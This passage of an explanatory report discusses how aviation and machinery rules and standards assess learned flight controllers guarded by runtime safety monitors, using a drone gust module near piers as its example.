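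TR 5469 similarly grades AI by how closely it is connected to a safety function and how well existing methods can verify it. The least demanding grade of use is for AI that can't affect the safety function because engineers have separated the two. A gust module behind an independent monitor might qualify, but not if the monitor gets its distance readings from the network's own camera system.

### Where the network itself needs evidence

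A designer can claim this credit for an outside guard only if the guard is itself trustworthy. The Machinery Regulation's high-risk list includes safety components with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning, and systems of the same kind built into a machine. According to the European Parliament's summary, an outside body has to assess these. On a ground robot, a conventional monitor around a learned controller would avoid this route to outside assessment, but a learned switch like Miller and colleagues' or a learned filter like Zhang and colleagues' probably would not. A company that replaces a cautious hand-written monitor with a better-performing network may therefore gain speed but face a much heavier assessment.

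The regulation also restricts learning after sale. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operator may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. The assessment must also cover foreseeable hazards from the machine's intended evolution. A robot that keeps learning after sale can comply more easily if its guard stays fixed.

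EASA asks for evidence about the network in every case. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) argues that engineers can't separate a learned model's behaviour from its data and its learning process. Its suggested questions for applicants cover:

- the intended function, and the uses the system is not meant for;
- how the makers chose the data and whether they represent real conditions;
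- how the network performs on cases outside its training data, and how well it withstands disturbances;
- how the operator will detect a decline in performance after release.

A gust module trained in a simulator has no data set in the ordinary sense, so its makers would have to justify the simulator instead. They could compare the simulated gusts with winds recorded beside real piers, and report the module's results separately for corners, ledges and wind directions. A network that passes only on average in simulation would leave the second and third questions unanswered.

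A guard still has value to EASA. The agency wants the amount of evidence to match both the risk and how far the operation relies on the AI, and a monitor with a sound retreat module reduces that reliance. The June draft may go further. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a commentator's summary of the draft's opening chapters, it includes "delegated oversight", in which an independent system, which sounds much like a monitor, does the job of a watchful person. But the same summary lists assurance of the AI itself as a separate part of the framework, so a guard would probably reduce the evidence EASA wants about the network without removing the need for it.

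F3269 recommends that designers test the complex function as well as the guard, and that they not use a guard to make up for a poorly designed function. Unlike the requirements for the guard, these recommendations are not mandatory, so a maker could comply with the standard and present almost no evidence about the network. The assessor should still ask for that evidence, because a network that triggers the monitor on every pass gives the monitor far more chances to fail.

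### What the manufacturer decides

None of these documents specifies how close a drone may fly to a pier or how often a monitor may fail. F3269 leaves the designer to set the safe bounds, the thresholds at which the monitor acts and an acceptable rate of false alarms. It recommends preventing frequent switching between the network and the fallback controller but gives no minimum time between switches. Two companies could both follow it and set their monitors to act at 0.4 metres and 1.5 metres from a pier. The assessor has to judge each company's reasons for choosing its number, and can start by asking which measurement would have led the company to choose a different one.

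Under the Machinery Regulation, the manufacturer defines the task and the movement space. A broad definition makes the rule easy to satisfy, so the assessor should compare the definition with what the network trained on. If the movement space includes wet concrete but the network trained only on dry concrete, the definition is too broad.

A more basic uncertainty is whether the rules on self-evolving behaviour apply to an ordinary trained network at all. The regulation's definitions don't include the term. A narrow reading would cover only machines that keep learning after sale. Intertek (2025), a testing company, prefers a broader reading because it considers a trained network just as unpredictable whether or not it keeps learning. Its opinion doesn't bind courts or authorities. Until there is an official answer, a manufacturer using a frozen network would be safer assuming that the rules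 apply, because meeting them unnecessarily costs much less than recalling a product.

The Digital Omnibus raises a similar question about the guarded network. Under its new definition, AI counts as a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The provider determines the intended purpose, and the makers of the gust module can truthfully state that its purpose is to fly the drone. The second test is harder to apply because the definition doesn't specify whether to take the monitor into account. If the monitor works, a failure of the network leads to a retreat and nobody is in danger, but without the monitor the same failure would send the drone into the pier.

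The records that the law requires may not show what would have happened without a safety monitor. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to enable logs of the safety software's versions, kept for five years, and of the safety system's decisions, kept for one year. Those logs would show when a monitor intervened, but they need not include the network's commands at the time. An assessor who wants to know what would have happened should ask the makers to record both the interventions and the commands from the first flight.
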